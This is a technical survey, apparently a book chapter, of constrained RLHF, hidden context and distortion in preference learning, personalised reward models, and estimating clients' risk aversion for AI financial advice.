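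A checklist also directs annotators' attention to violations. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. From the second round of training onwards, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the model and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses, to deal with rare violations. They also started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that often produced both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt.

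What they wanted from the policy was a true hard constraint:

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y the policy might write

A language model can write an astronomical number of responses, and training samples only a few of them. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that keeping the cost of every possible response below zero is hard with neural networks. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the average instead:

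maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to (average of C(x, y)) + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger value makes the limit stricter. To solve the problem, the training program combines both parts into one quantity, which the policy minimises and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 maximises:

−(average R) + λ × (average C + d)

Training alternates between the two. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harmful responses are penalised more heavily. If it is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. At any given moment λ is still a weight that trades harm against helpfulness, but the developer sets the limit and training adjusts λ to meet it. In an ordinary reward model, the annotators' choices implicitly set that weight.

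Dai and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with subtracting the cost from the reward at a fixed weight. They tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of responses that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' own evaluation prompts. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original.

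These gains may not transfer fully to suitability. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a policy trained on the helpfulness reward alone, with no cost model, beat its starting point on harmlessness in 60.7% of comparisons, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. Helpfulness and harmlessness tend to go together in this kind of data, so part of the improvement comes without any constraint. They may not go together in financial advice, because the confident answer that annotators find helpful may ignore the deadline.

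### A safe average with unsafe answers

A limit on the average cost lets very safe responses offset dangerous ones. Suppose an assistant gives nine customers extremely cautious advice, with a cost of −2 each, and gives the 68-year-old a plan with a cost of +10. The average is −0.8, so the assistant meets a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation".

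A Safe RLHF model based on Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit of zero, yet 9.4% of its responses were above the limit. The proposed remedy replaces each response's cost C with max(C, 0), so that a response with a cost of −10 counts as 0 and can't offset one above the limit. The penalty weight in this method can only rise during training. With this method, the share of responses above the limit fell to 3.9%, and the average helpfulness score rose.

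In theory, this version is equivalent to a hard constraint on every response, but only if the penalty weight can grow without bound. Peng and colleagues capped the weight to keep training under control, so violations incur a large penalty that a high enough reward can still outweigh.

Other researchers have kept a limit on the policy's overall behaviour but made it stricter or more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) dampens the oscillations that can arise between the policy and the multiplier during training. When they oscillate, only the average over all training steps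 settles on the right answer, but developers deploy the model from the last step.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, because an average can hide rare catastrophes. At every level of cost, the new policy must be no more likely to exceed that level than a reference policy is. This prevents a developer from offsetting a few disasters with many mild improvements. But the standard is relative, so if the reference policy gives dangerous advice to one customer in 50, the new one may do so too. Limits on average cost remain common, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats them as the standard form of the problem.

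All of these methods also depend on the cost model to recognise violations. Dai and colleagues' cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, correctly classified 85.8% of responses as safe or unsafe. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the cost model classified 91% of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe, and 96% of those from their own method. GPT-4, judging responses to mostly different prompts, rated 51% and 72% as safe. The prompts account for some of the difference, but a policy can also produce responses that a cost model classifies as safe and another judge does not.

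Dai and colleagues recommend additional checks before and after the model responds. A check on the finished response can block it regardless of its other merits, like a pass-or-fail item in a rubric. If 2.45% of responses broke a rule and a check caught 86% of those, about 3 in 1,000 responses would break the rule and still reach users. Some constraints don't need a learned judge. For example, once a system has extracted the figures from the conversation and the plan, arithmetic can show whether the plan holds $250,000 in cash for the 68-year-old.

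## What does the model learn when the right answer depends on the person?

Checking the arithmetic in the 68-year-old's plan works only if she has mentioned the $250,000 and the 18 months, and people often leave such facts out of their questions. An annotator may know or guess them, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the response.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects people's judgements but is absent from the reward model's input. It is very common, because annotators differ in their circumstances and tastes, and developers usually pool their labels anonymously. Some datasets also mix labels that answer different questions, such as which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. Random lapses of judgement count as hidden context too.

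One paper gives the example of a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the customers' rankings teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

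### Three plans and two kinds of client

Suppose all of an adviser's clients send the same message asking how to invest their savings. Of these clients, 60% won't need the money for decades and 40% will need it soon, but the message doesn't say which. The three possible plans have these values for them:

| | Aggressive plan A | Balanced plan M | Cautious plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of clients (need the money late) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
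| 40% of clients (need the money soon) | −10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean value | −3.4 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

If every client votes for the plan with the higher value, A beats both M and C by 60 to 40, although its mean value is by far the lowest. M also beats C by 60 to 40.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on such votes ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. With three plans, each client gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Among 100 clients, A gets 120 points, M gets 100 and C gets 80. Dividing by the maximum of 200 gives each plan's average chance of beating one of the others, which is 0.6 for A, 0.5 for M and 0.4 for C. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for M and −0.27 for C, so the model ranks the plans in the exact reverse of their order by mean value.

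The proof assumes unlimited votes, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. But collecting more votes or using a larger network brings the model closer to the Borda order, so neither would correct the ranking.

Borda count can also pass over an option that beats every rival head to head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Here A beats every rival and Borda count chooses it, so a voting rule that always picked such a winner would give the same result. Another weakness is that Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 40% falsely ranked M first and C second, M would beat A by 140 points to 120, and they would avoid A, the plan that ruins them.

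Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of mean values if the hidden facts shift each response's value by independent amounts drawn from the same distribution (with a mild condition on its shape). These assumptions might roughly hold for preferences about phrasing, but they clearly fail for investments, where needing the money soon changes the value of C by 0.2 and the value of A by 11.

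### Lost context and lost intensity

The votes in the example lack two kinds of information. One is context, meaning which clients need their money soon. If the reward model had that information, the votes would be enough for it to rank A first for the 60% and C first for the 40%. The mean value would then be 1, higher than any single plan can achieve, and nobody would need to know that the bad outcome was −10 rather than −1.

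The other is intensity, or how much better one plan is than another. This matters if the model cannot distinguish between the clients and must recommend one plan to all of them. Suppose the plans' values for the 40% were 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 instead of −10, 0.5 and 1. Each client would still rank the plans in the same order, so the votes would not change. But A would now have the highest mean value, 0.92, against 0.88 for M and 0.84 for C. A method that receives only the votes cannot distinguish these two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons like these can always recover the order of mean values, even from unlimited data.

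Recovering the mean would not always be desirable either. It can favour whichever group has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. A broker also owes a duty to each customer, so large gains for 60% of clients would not excuse an unsuitable recommendation to the rest. For suitability, restoring the missing context is the better remedy where possible.

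### What noisy choices reveal

The example assumes that clients always vote for the better plan, even when the difference is tiny. Real people waver over close calls, and their wavering gives some information about how strong their preferences are.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each person a separate Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the log-odds that a client chooses one option over another equal the difference between that client's values for the two options in the table. The 60% then choose A over M only 52% of the time, and the 40% almost never choose A. A therefore wins only about a third of its comparisons, and the Borda order becomes C, M, A, the same as the order by mean value.

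But wavering can't always show how much a client stands to lose. A client who would lose 10 points and one who would lose 100 both reject A almost every time, so their votes look the same. The signal also weakens if few people are at risk. If only 4% of clients need their money soon, A still has the lowest mean value, at 0.56, but it returns to first place because it beats M in 50.4% of comparisons and C in 52.8%.

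Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss as distortion, which is the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value of the policy that training produces. They scale everyone's values to lie between 0 and 1 and use a number β for how closely choices follow values. If each person makes one comparison, then even with unlimited people, no method can guarantee a distortion below

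(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

once there are many possible responses. In the example β is 11, because the values span 11 points, and the bound is about 5.5.

The proof constructs a population whose votes don't show which response is best. A small minority values one response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else slightly prefers the other responses. The proof sets the group sizes so that every comparison splits 50–50, even though the minority's favourite has 5.5 times the average value of any other response.

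Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this bound. When training doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its starting point, its distortion can reach about β and is at most the square of the bound, or about 30 in the example. When training keeps the policy close to its starting point, the worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β. DPO has the same problem in this analysis. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback meets the 5.5 bound exactly. It uses no scores and looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat, on average, in more than half of comparisons. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Nash learning also depends on clients' wavering, since it would choose A if they always voted for the better plan.

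### The same loss with a single judge

How strongly people prefer one answer to another can matter even if everyone agrees on which is better. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) assume one standard of quality, a labeller who applies it without error, and unlimited comparisons on every prompt. They describe a language model as a set of ways of answering, learned in its initial training, and a rule that picks one for each prompt. RLHF changes only the rule. The model cannot distinguish all the prompts it might receive, so it has to treat many of them alike, just as the adviser had to treat different clients alike.

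In a simple case, the model must use the same approach for three prompts. One approach is best on two of them and worst on the third. Another is second-best on all three but has the highest total value. Borda count and RLHF both select the first approach.

The main theorem shows that, for every pretrained model and every training method that uses only comparisons, there is some standard of quality by which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one. The factor by which it falls short grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of ways of answering. A second theorem allows for noise, so that a response worth 3 beats one worth 1 three times out of four. The bound on the factor then grows in direct proportion to the number of ways of answering. Noise helps much more if choices follow the usual exponential formula, but a developer would have to know that they do.

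Zhao and colleagues tested whether comparisons penalise careful strategies. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they selected two correct answers, one direct and one that included a self-correction or recheck. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for an annotator, chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. This is another reason clarifying questions may lose votes, since they slightly inconvenience most people even though they greatly help a few.

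In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a related result for a developer with one consistent set of preferences over whole models. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt do not show how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another, so no method that relies only on these comparisons can always find the developer's preferred model. Training makes such trade-offs anyway. In one DPO run, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of the 100 validation prompts ended higher than it started.

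Both papers recommend collecting some judgements of how strong people's preferences are. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor using very few such judgements, in proportion to the squared logarithm of the number of options. Such a judgement could be as simple as a flag on an especially bad response. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Annotators reported that this took 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons.

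A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. The first model had an advantage because it had trained on the same kind of label. The result still shows that Bradley–Terry gaps were a poor substitute for the intensity people reported, although the payments were hypothetical.

### Giving the reward model the context

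The most direct way to handle hidden context is to include it in the model's input. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the task into identifying the context and then judging the responses given that context. They show that the total error is at most the sum of the errors from these two steps. If a model judges well once it has the context, the remaining problem is to obtain that context.

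To test the second step, they used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two responses depends entirely on the context. For instance, one essay on pineapple pizza suits a nutrition student, while another suits a student entering a business competition. Some contexts state a criterion, such as "considers the economic impact", while others describe the user's situation, and the model has to infer the criterion.

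| | No context | Situation described | Criterion stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 52% | 81% | 93% |
| Reward model fine-tuned on such examples | 51% | 96% | 99% |

Context clearly helps, and fine-tuning helps further, though the fine-tuned model had trained on examples from the same generator. These models are old, and newer ones may close more of the gap between the last two columns. The gap matters in finance because clients describe their situations rather than the criteria a good answer should meet. The 68-year-old, for example, mentions 18 months without asking for an answer that "holds enough cash to cover a withdrawal".

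Pitis and colleagues also found that models sometimes ignored the context. They told each model that the user wanted bad examples, so it should rate worse responses higher. On one dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model still preferred the normally better response 86.5% of the time. Even GPT-4 Turbo did so 31% of the time.

The first step, obtaining the facts, may be harder. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) studied the health and personal finance advice of finished assistants, including GPT-5. Professionals wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, and a language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, with and without seeing the profile. Answers that scored about 5 without a profile scored about 3 when the profile described a highly vulnerable person, and 5 or 6 when it described someone with low vulnerability.

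The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to the question. In one version, these were the facts users said they would be most likely to mention, and in another, the facts professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither version closed the gap. No human experts checked the judge's ratings, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Still, the result suggests that a reward model given only a realistic prompt will often lack facts that affect safety.

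### Scores with a range, and scores for each person

If the context is unavailable, a reward model can still indicate that it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the model outputs a range of possible values for each response instead of one number. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and training adjusts both to make the observed choices more probable. If the range is wide, the response's value probably depends on something outside the input.

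One test of the method used a dataset from Anthropic in which half the labels record which response was more helpful and the other half record which was more harmless. The reward model's input does not include which criterion a label reflects, so the criterion is hidden context. The models then scored responses to prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. Ordinary reward models scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4% of the time when trained on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% when trained on the harmlessness labels, and 25.1% when trained on both.

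The distributional model detected the mixture. It attributed 0.89 of the variation in value to the text itself for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. When the researchers scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, one version of the model rated the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The cautious scoring lowered the rate of harmful preferences, because the same version rated the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time when the researchers used its average score.

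This method still learns from comparisons, so it cannot learn how strongly people prefer an answer if the votes don't show it. In the example with the three plans, a wide range for A and a narrow one for C fit the votes exactly as well as the reverse. A rule meant to avoid risk might therefore penalise the cautious plan. With more varied data, the ranges become more informative, and a developer could use them to find prompts where the assistant should ask a question before answering.

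Another approach is to learn a separate score for each person. One person provides few labels, so these methods share most of the model between users. Variational preference learning (VPL), for example, summarises a user's past choices in a few numbers that adjust a shared reward model. Pitis and colleagues used a written summary instead. GPT-4 Turbo simulated five users with different profiles, then inferred a profile for each from a sample of their choices. With no profile, the reward model correctly predicted 53% of the users' other choices. A profile inferred from two choices raised this to 64%, one inferred from 32 choices to 76%, and the true profile to 80%.

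The 68-year-old's past choices may show that she likes short answers, but they won't show when she needs her money, and even her risk tolerance is hard to infer from them. Scoring answers accurately for her may not be enough to serve her well either. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) found that, in simulated robot control, some users' reward models were much harder to train a policy on than others, which left those users poorly served.

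A developer can account for differences between groups of people, instead of using one score for everyone or one for each person. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to overlapping groups that the developer names in advance, such as retirees and people who need their money within two years. The method needs only one comparison per person. With enough data, it achieves the best possible worst-case distortion for every group at once. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups require more people overall.

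If the members of a group share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning that almost nothing is lost. This is true of the clients in the example, since everyone who needs the money late prefers A and everyone who needs it soon prefers C. If group membership is unrelated to what people prefer, the old bound still applies. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone received the same mix. The method only works if the assistant has information on which groups a person belongs to, both in training and in use.

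### How well current reward models adapt

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,830 questions on arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user with a list of criteria for a good answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that follows the criteria and another that deliberately avoids them. Human annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5 on how well they met the criteria, and gave about 4.9 to those written to follow them and about 1.5 to those written to avoid them.

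The best reward model was Gemini-3-Flash itself, with accuracies between 72.36% and 75.94% in the three domains. The main test gives the reward model no information about the user, so these figures measure how often general judgement happens to agree with personal criteria, and a perfect score would require guessing. The rejected responses were also slightly worse in general, with average helpfulness ratings of 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred ones, so a model could beat chance without any personalisation.

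The tests that did include user information are more relevant to hidden context. Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues gave reward models up to ten of the user's past questions and accounts of their situation. When they first used a separate model to turn that history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original level. This fits Pitis and colleagues' finding that models use a stated criterion better than one they have to derive from a description.

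Specialised personal reward models did poorly in the main test. VPL scored between 58% and 67%, and PAL scored about 50%, no better than guessing. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from several.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) states the preference in the prompt, so the reward model doesn't have to guess it. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then wrote a prompt to match each one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether the ranking stays the same when only the wording changes.

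The best of 24 reward models picked the matching response in 69.97% of pairs, but ranked it first among four responses only 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. So a developer using this model to choose among four drafts would pick the wrong one about half the time, even when the user states what they want. The benchmark covers style, which is a matter of degree, and does not show whether the same models would detect a contraindication or a deadline.

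### When several answers are acceptable

People can prefer different answers and still find the same one acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 prompts on local and often value-laden topics. They marked each response as acceptable or not, without having to pick a winner. For example, 1957 and 1963 are both defensible answers to when Malaysia became independent, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and the larger federation was formed in 1963.

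Three people judged the responses to each prompt, and on 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps only the most accepted response would discard the others. The response in the third position was the single winner on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73 prompts.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more acceptable responses. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended the discarded responses from a coherent local or practical point of view. The study did not train a reward model on the votes.

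Judgements of acceptability would help with the three investment plans. Suppose each client accepts any plan with a positive value. M and C are then acceptable to everyone, while A is acceptable to only 60%. These labels identify A, which the pairwise votes ranked first, as the plan that could ruin 40% of the clients, without anyone having to estimate the size of the loss. They don't settle the choice between M and C, but choosing wrongly between those two would cost far less than choosing A.

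## Can risk tolerance be recovered from a person's choices?

Methods that learn a separate score for each person depend on past choices revealing what that person wants. Risk tolerance is a good test of this assumption because economists have long estimated it from choices and have exact formulas for it. Even with those formulas, the same choices can fit either high or low risk tolerance.

### Expected utility and certainty equivalents

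Suppose a person can take $50 for certain or a gamble that pays $20 or $80 with equal chances. The gamble also pays $50 on average, but many people prefer the certain $50. Expected utility theory explains this by assigning each sum of money a utility, a number for how much the person values it. The value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, gaining $30 from $50 adds less utility than losing $30 takes away, so the person prefers the certain sum.

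One of the most common curves has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

u(m) = m^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln m if γ = 1

Here m is the sum of money and γ is the person's risk aversion. At γ = 0 only the average payout matters, and a higher γ means more caution. "Constant relative" means the person's attitude to risk stays the same if every sum is multiplied by the same number. Someone who would swap this gamble for $40 would also swap one with payouts ten times as large for $400.

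A gamble's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that a person values exactly as much as the gamble. For γ = 1, the average utility of the gamble is (ln 20 + ln 80)/2, or about 3.69, which is ln 40. The certainty equivalent is therefore $40, and this person would give up $10 of the certain $50 to avoid the gamble. A person with γ = 2 would give up $18.

### More caution, fewer safe choices

Real people don't always choose the option they value more, so economists add noise. In a random utility model, each option's utility gets a random error, and the person picks whichever total is higher. With the most common kind of error, the chance of choosing the safe option is the sigmoid of the utility gap, as in the Bradley–Terry model:

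P(safe) = σ(u(50) − average of u(20) and u(80))

A more cautious person should choose the certain $50 more often. In the third column below, the predicted share rises and then falls:

| Risk aversion γ | Utility gap | Share choosing $50 | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Share choosing $50, scored by certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | $50.00 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 72% | $47.54 | 56% |
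| 0.5 | 0.73 | 67% | $45.00 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 56% | $40.00 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 50% | $32.00 | 86% |

The cause is the unit of utility. At γ = 2, the utilities are −0.02 for the certain $50 and −0.03125 for the gamble. Their difference is tiny compared with noise of size 1, even though the person would pay $18 to avoid the gamble. The unit is also arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 would leave the person's ranking of gambles unchanged, but the predicted share would jump from 50% to almost 100%.

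*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) proved that the problem is general. For any two gambles where cautious people prefer one and bolder people prefer the other, if the size of the noise is fixed, the model predicts that beyond some level of risk aversion, the more cautious a person is, the more often they will choose the riskier gamble. The proof covers CRRA and the other standard curve, constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the person's attitude unchanged.

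This makes risk aversion hard to estimate from choices. If someone takes the $50 in 67% of repeated choices, their risk aversion (γ) could be 0.5 or about 0.12. A person with the higher value would give up $5 to avoid the gamble, and one with the lower value only about $1. Someone who is indifferent to risk would take the $50 in 50% of choices, and someone with γ = 2 would take it almost exactly as often.

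The estimates also have a ceiling, because at this noise level the predicted share taking the $50 never goes much above 72%. If a very cautious person takes the $50 nine times out of ten, the best-fitting risk aversion is just over 0.25, which is far too low. Larger sums make the problem worse. In one of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, people choose between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. Anyone with γ above 0.19 prefers the $5, but the predicted share choosing it starts to fall once γ passes 0.75. As the payouts grow, that turning point moves down towards 0.19.

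Their remedy, the random parameter model, puts the noise in the person's risk aversion instead of in the utilities, as if people were a little bolder on some days than on others. In the example with $20 and $80, the person takes the $50 whenever that day's risk aversion is above zero. The probability of taking it always rises with the person's typical γ. With logistic noise of scale 1, it is 62% for a typical γ of 0.5 and 88% for a typical γ of 2.

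Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both models to 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults. The estimated risk aversion was 0.66 with noise in the utilities and 0.75 with noise in the risk aversion. For the most cautious fifth, the estimates were about 1.5 and 1.9. An assumption about noise can therefore change the estimate considerably, especially for the most cautious clients. Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison doesn't prove that the higher estimates are right.

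### Scoring in dollars

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism of plain utility scores but argue that economists have demanded too much of the alternatives to them. They describe two gambles that each have a one-in-three chance of paying only 4. Otherwise, one pays 10 and the other pays 9 or 12 with equal chances. A moderately cautious person prefers the steady 10. An extremely cautious person thinks almost entirely about the worst outcome, which is the same in both gambles, so they are nearly indifferent. It is therefore reasonable for a model to predict nearly even choices for this person, and the gambles are a poor test of caution.

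A simple alternative is to score each option by its certainty equivalent, so that both the gap and the noise are in dollars. With a noise scale of $10, the share choosing the safe option now rises steadily from 50% to 86% (last column of the table). Keffert and Schweizer confirm that this works whenever one of the options is a guaranteed sum.

Scoring by certainty equivalents can still fail when both options are risky. One question in the Danish experiment offered a choice between an even chance of 4,500 or 50 kroner and an even chance of 2,500 or 1,000 kroner. With plain utility scores, the predicted share choosing the safer gamble starts to fall once risk aversion passes about 0.49. With certainty equivalents under CRRA, it starts to fall at 1.67. The same kind of failure occurs in 36 of the experiment's 40 questions, and the other four have no risk in either option. This limits the method's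 use in financial advice, since an adviser usually compares portfolios that all carry some risk.

Keffert and Schweizer instead propose scoring by a premium, the amount of money one would have to add to the worse gamble to make it as attractive as the better one. For the gambles in the Danish experiment, this premium always moves in favour of the safer option as risk aversion rises.

Researchers can also estimate the amount of noise separately for each person. When Keffert and Schweizer fitted plain utility scores with the same noise for all 253 Danes, every estimate fell between −1 and 1. Letting the noise vary by person changed the estimate by more than 0.2 for 164 of them, and brought the results mostly into line with those from the better-behaved models. Conte and Hey (2026), in *REDRUM*, similarly conclude from simulations that the distortion is a concern only under restrictive assumptions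 about the noise, such as imposing one scale on tasks that need different ones.

Giving each person a separate noise level can fit the observed choices well and still produce odd predictions about new ones. In *Risk Aversion Reversals*, Sung and Wincelberg (2026) describe Anne, whose risk aversion is 0.8, and Bob, whose risk aversion is 0.3 and whose choices are noisier. Offered either a certain $8 or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the certain option 60% of the time and Bob 57%. If all the sums triple, the same fitted models predict 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob, so Bob now takes the certain option more often despite his lower risk aversion. Sung and Wincelberg prove that with CRRA or CARA curves, some reversal occurs whatever each person's noise level, even if the noise also varies smoothly from one choice to another. Switching to certainty equivalents doesn't, in general, remove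 the reversals. Sung and Wincelberg recommend utility curves that don't force reversals, such as mixtures of two CRRA curves.

How much this matters depends on what the estimates are used for. An app that estimates a client's risk aversion from choices over a few dollars, then uses that estimate to invest her life savings, relies on the same kind of extrapolation that went wrong for Anne and Bob.

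### What carries over to reward models

None of this is an argument against reward models in general. Training fits their scores freely to text rather than deriving them from a risk-aversion formula, so the 72% ceiling doesn't apply. If annotators prefer the safer of two plans 90% of the time, the gap between their scores can grow to 2.2 points.

The problem arises when a developer estimates a client's risk aversion from her choices and then uses the estimate to rank new portfolios. It also arises when the developer treats the size of her score gap as a measure of caution, since the gap also reflects how consistently she chooses.

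### What language models learn from past choices

Instead of using formulas, a developer could give a language model a record of the client's choices and ask it for recommendations. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, using simulated customers whose preferences they knew exactly. Each customer split a budget of 100 between two assets whose prices varied from round to round. Each asset paid out in a different one of two equally likely states of the world.

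Two numbers described each customer. One was risk aversion, as in the CRRA formula. The other was disappointment aversion, β, which sets how much extra weight the customer gives to the worse outcome:

value = u(better outcome) × 1/(2+β) + u(worse outcome) × (1+β)/(2+β)

At β = 0, both outcomes count equally and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. At β = 0.9, the worse outcome gets about 66% of the weight. A negative β means the person gives more weight to the better outcome.

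The researchers showed each language model up to 125 of a customer's past choices and asked it to recommend splits for 25 new sets of prices. They compared the recommendations with the customer's ideal choices and worked out which values of risk aversion and disappointment aversion would best explain them.

GPT-5 learned risk aversion much better than disappointment aversion. For a typical customer, with a risk aversion of 0.45 and a disappointment aversion (β) of 0.1, its recommendations were within 5% of the ideal after five choices and no closer after 125. As GPT-5 saw more choices, the risk aversion implied by its advice moved towards the true value, but the implied β stayed near zero, as if the customer had no special dislike of bad outcomes. More choices helped GPT-5 learn risk aversion when the customer was highly risk-averse, but often didn't when she was only slightly so.

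The other models did not share this pattern. Claude recovered both numbers across most of the range. Gemini improved mainly for customers with high disappointment aversion. Three standard machine-learning methods, all much simpler than a language model, also recovered both numbers well, so the choices contained the information and GPT-5 failed to extract it. Newer models may do better. The test was also easier than real life, because the simulated customers never made mistakes or changed their minds.

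Real choices are noisier, and it is less clear which preferences we can infer from them. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) recounts that Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that how often a person chooses each option can determine the distribution of their varying preferences, if all of those preferences follow expected utility. The 2026 paper examines whether the same holds for theories such as disappointment aversion.

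A language model may be more useful for making a first guess at a person's preferences than for doing the whole estimate. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model guesses what a particular user probably cares about, such as how much they would pay for a feature. A program turns this guess into starting values for a conventional choice model, then updates them with the user's actual choices. Using the language model to predict directly from past choices was never significantly better than this method, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate. *Conv-FinRe* (2026) offers a more realistic test for finance, in which a language model has to infer a client's attitude to risk over repeated conversations while three advisers with different priorities make competing recommendations.

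### The same client, asked twice

Advisers usually ask clients directly how much risk they are willing to take, which is quicker, but the answers are noisy too. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, used a US government survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from "substantial" to none. In 3,712 households the same person answered both times, and 41% of these people gave a different answer the second time.

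The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.47. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept the same relative positions, and 0 would mean that the earlier answers didn't help predict the later ones. The 2008 financial crisis came between the interviews, so some people's attitudes probably changed. But a Swiss and German study with no crisis in between found similar instability. Participants rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and six months later the ratings of 36% of the 171 people in the audit's sample had changed by at least two points.

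To see how this affects advice, Bakshi and colleagues built profiles of 800 of the US households, listing age, education, income, net worth and financial assets. They asked seven language models from five companies what share of each household's financial assets should be in stocks. Each model advised each household twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, with everything else unchanged.

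The recommended share of stocks changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For households whose answer had changed, the difference was 24 to 35 points. Repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so most of the difference came from the client's answer rather than randomness in the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the smallest average change and Mistral Large 4 the largest. Rewording the prompt had little effect, as did adding an instruction to act in the client's best interest.

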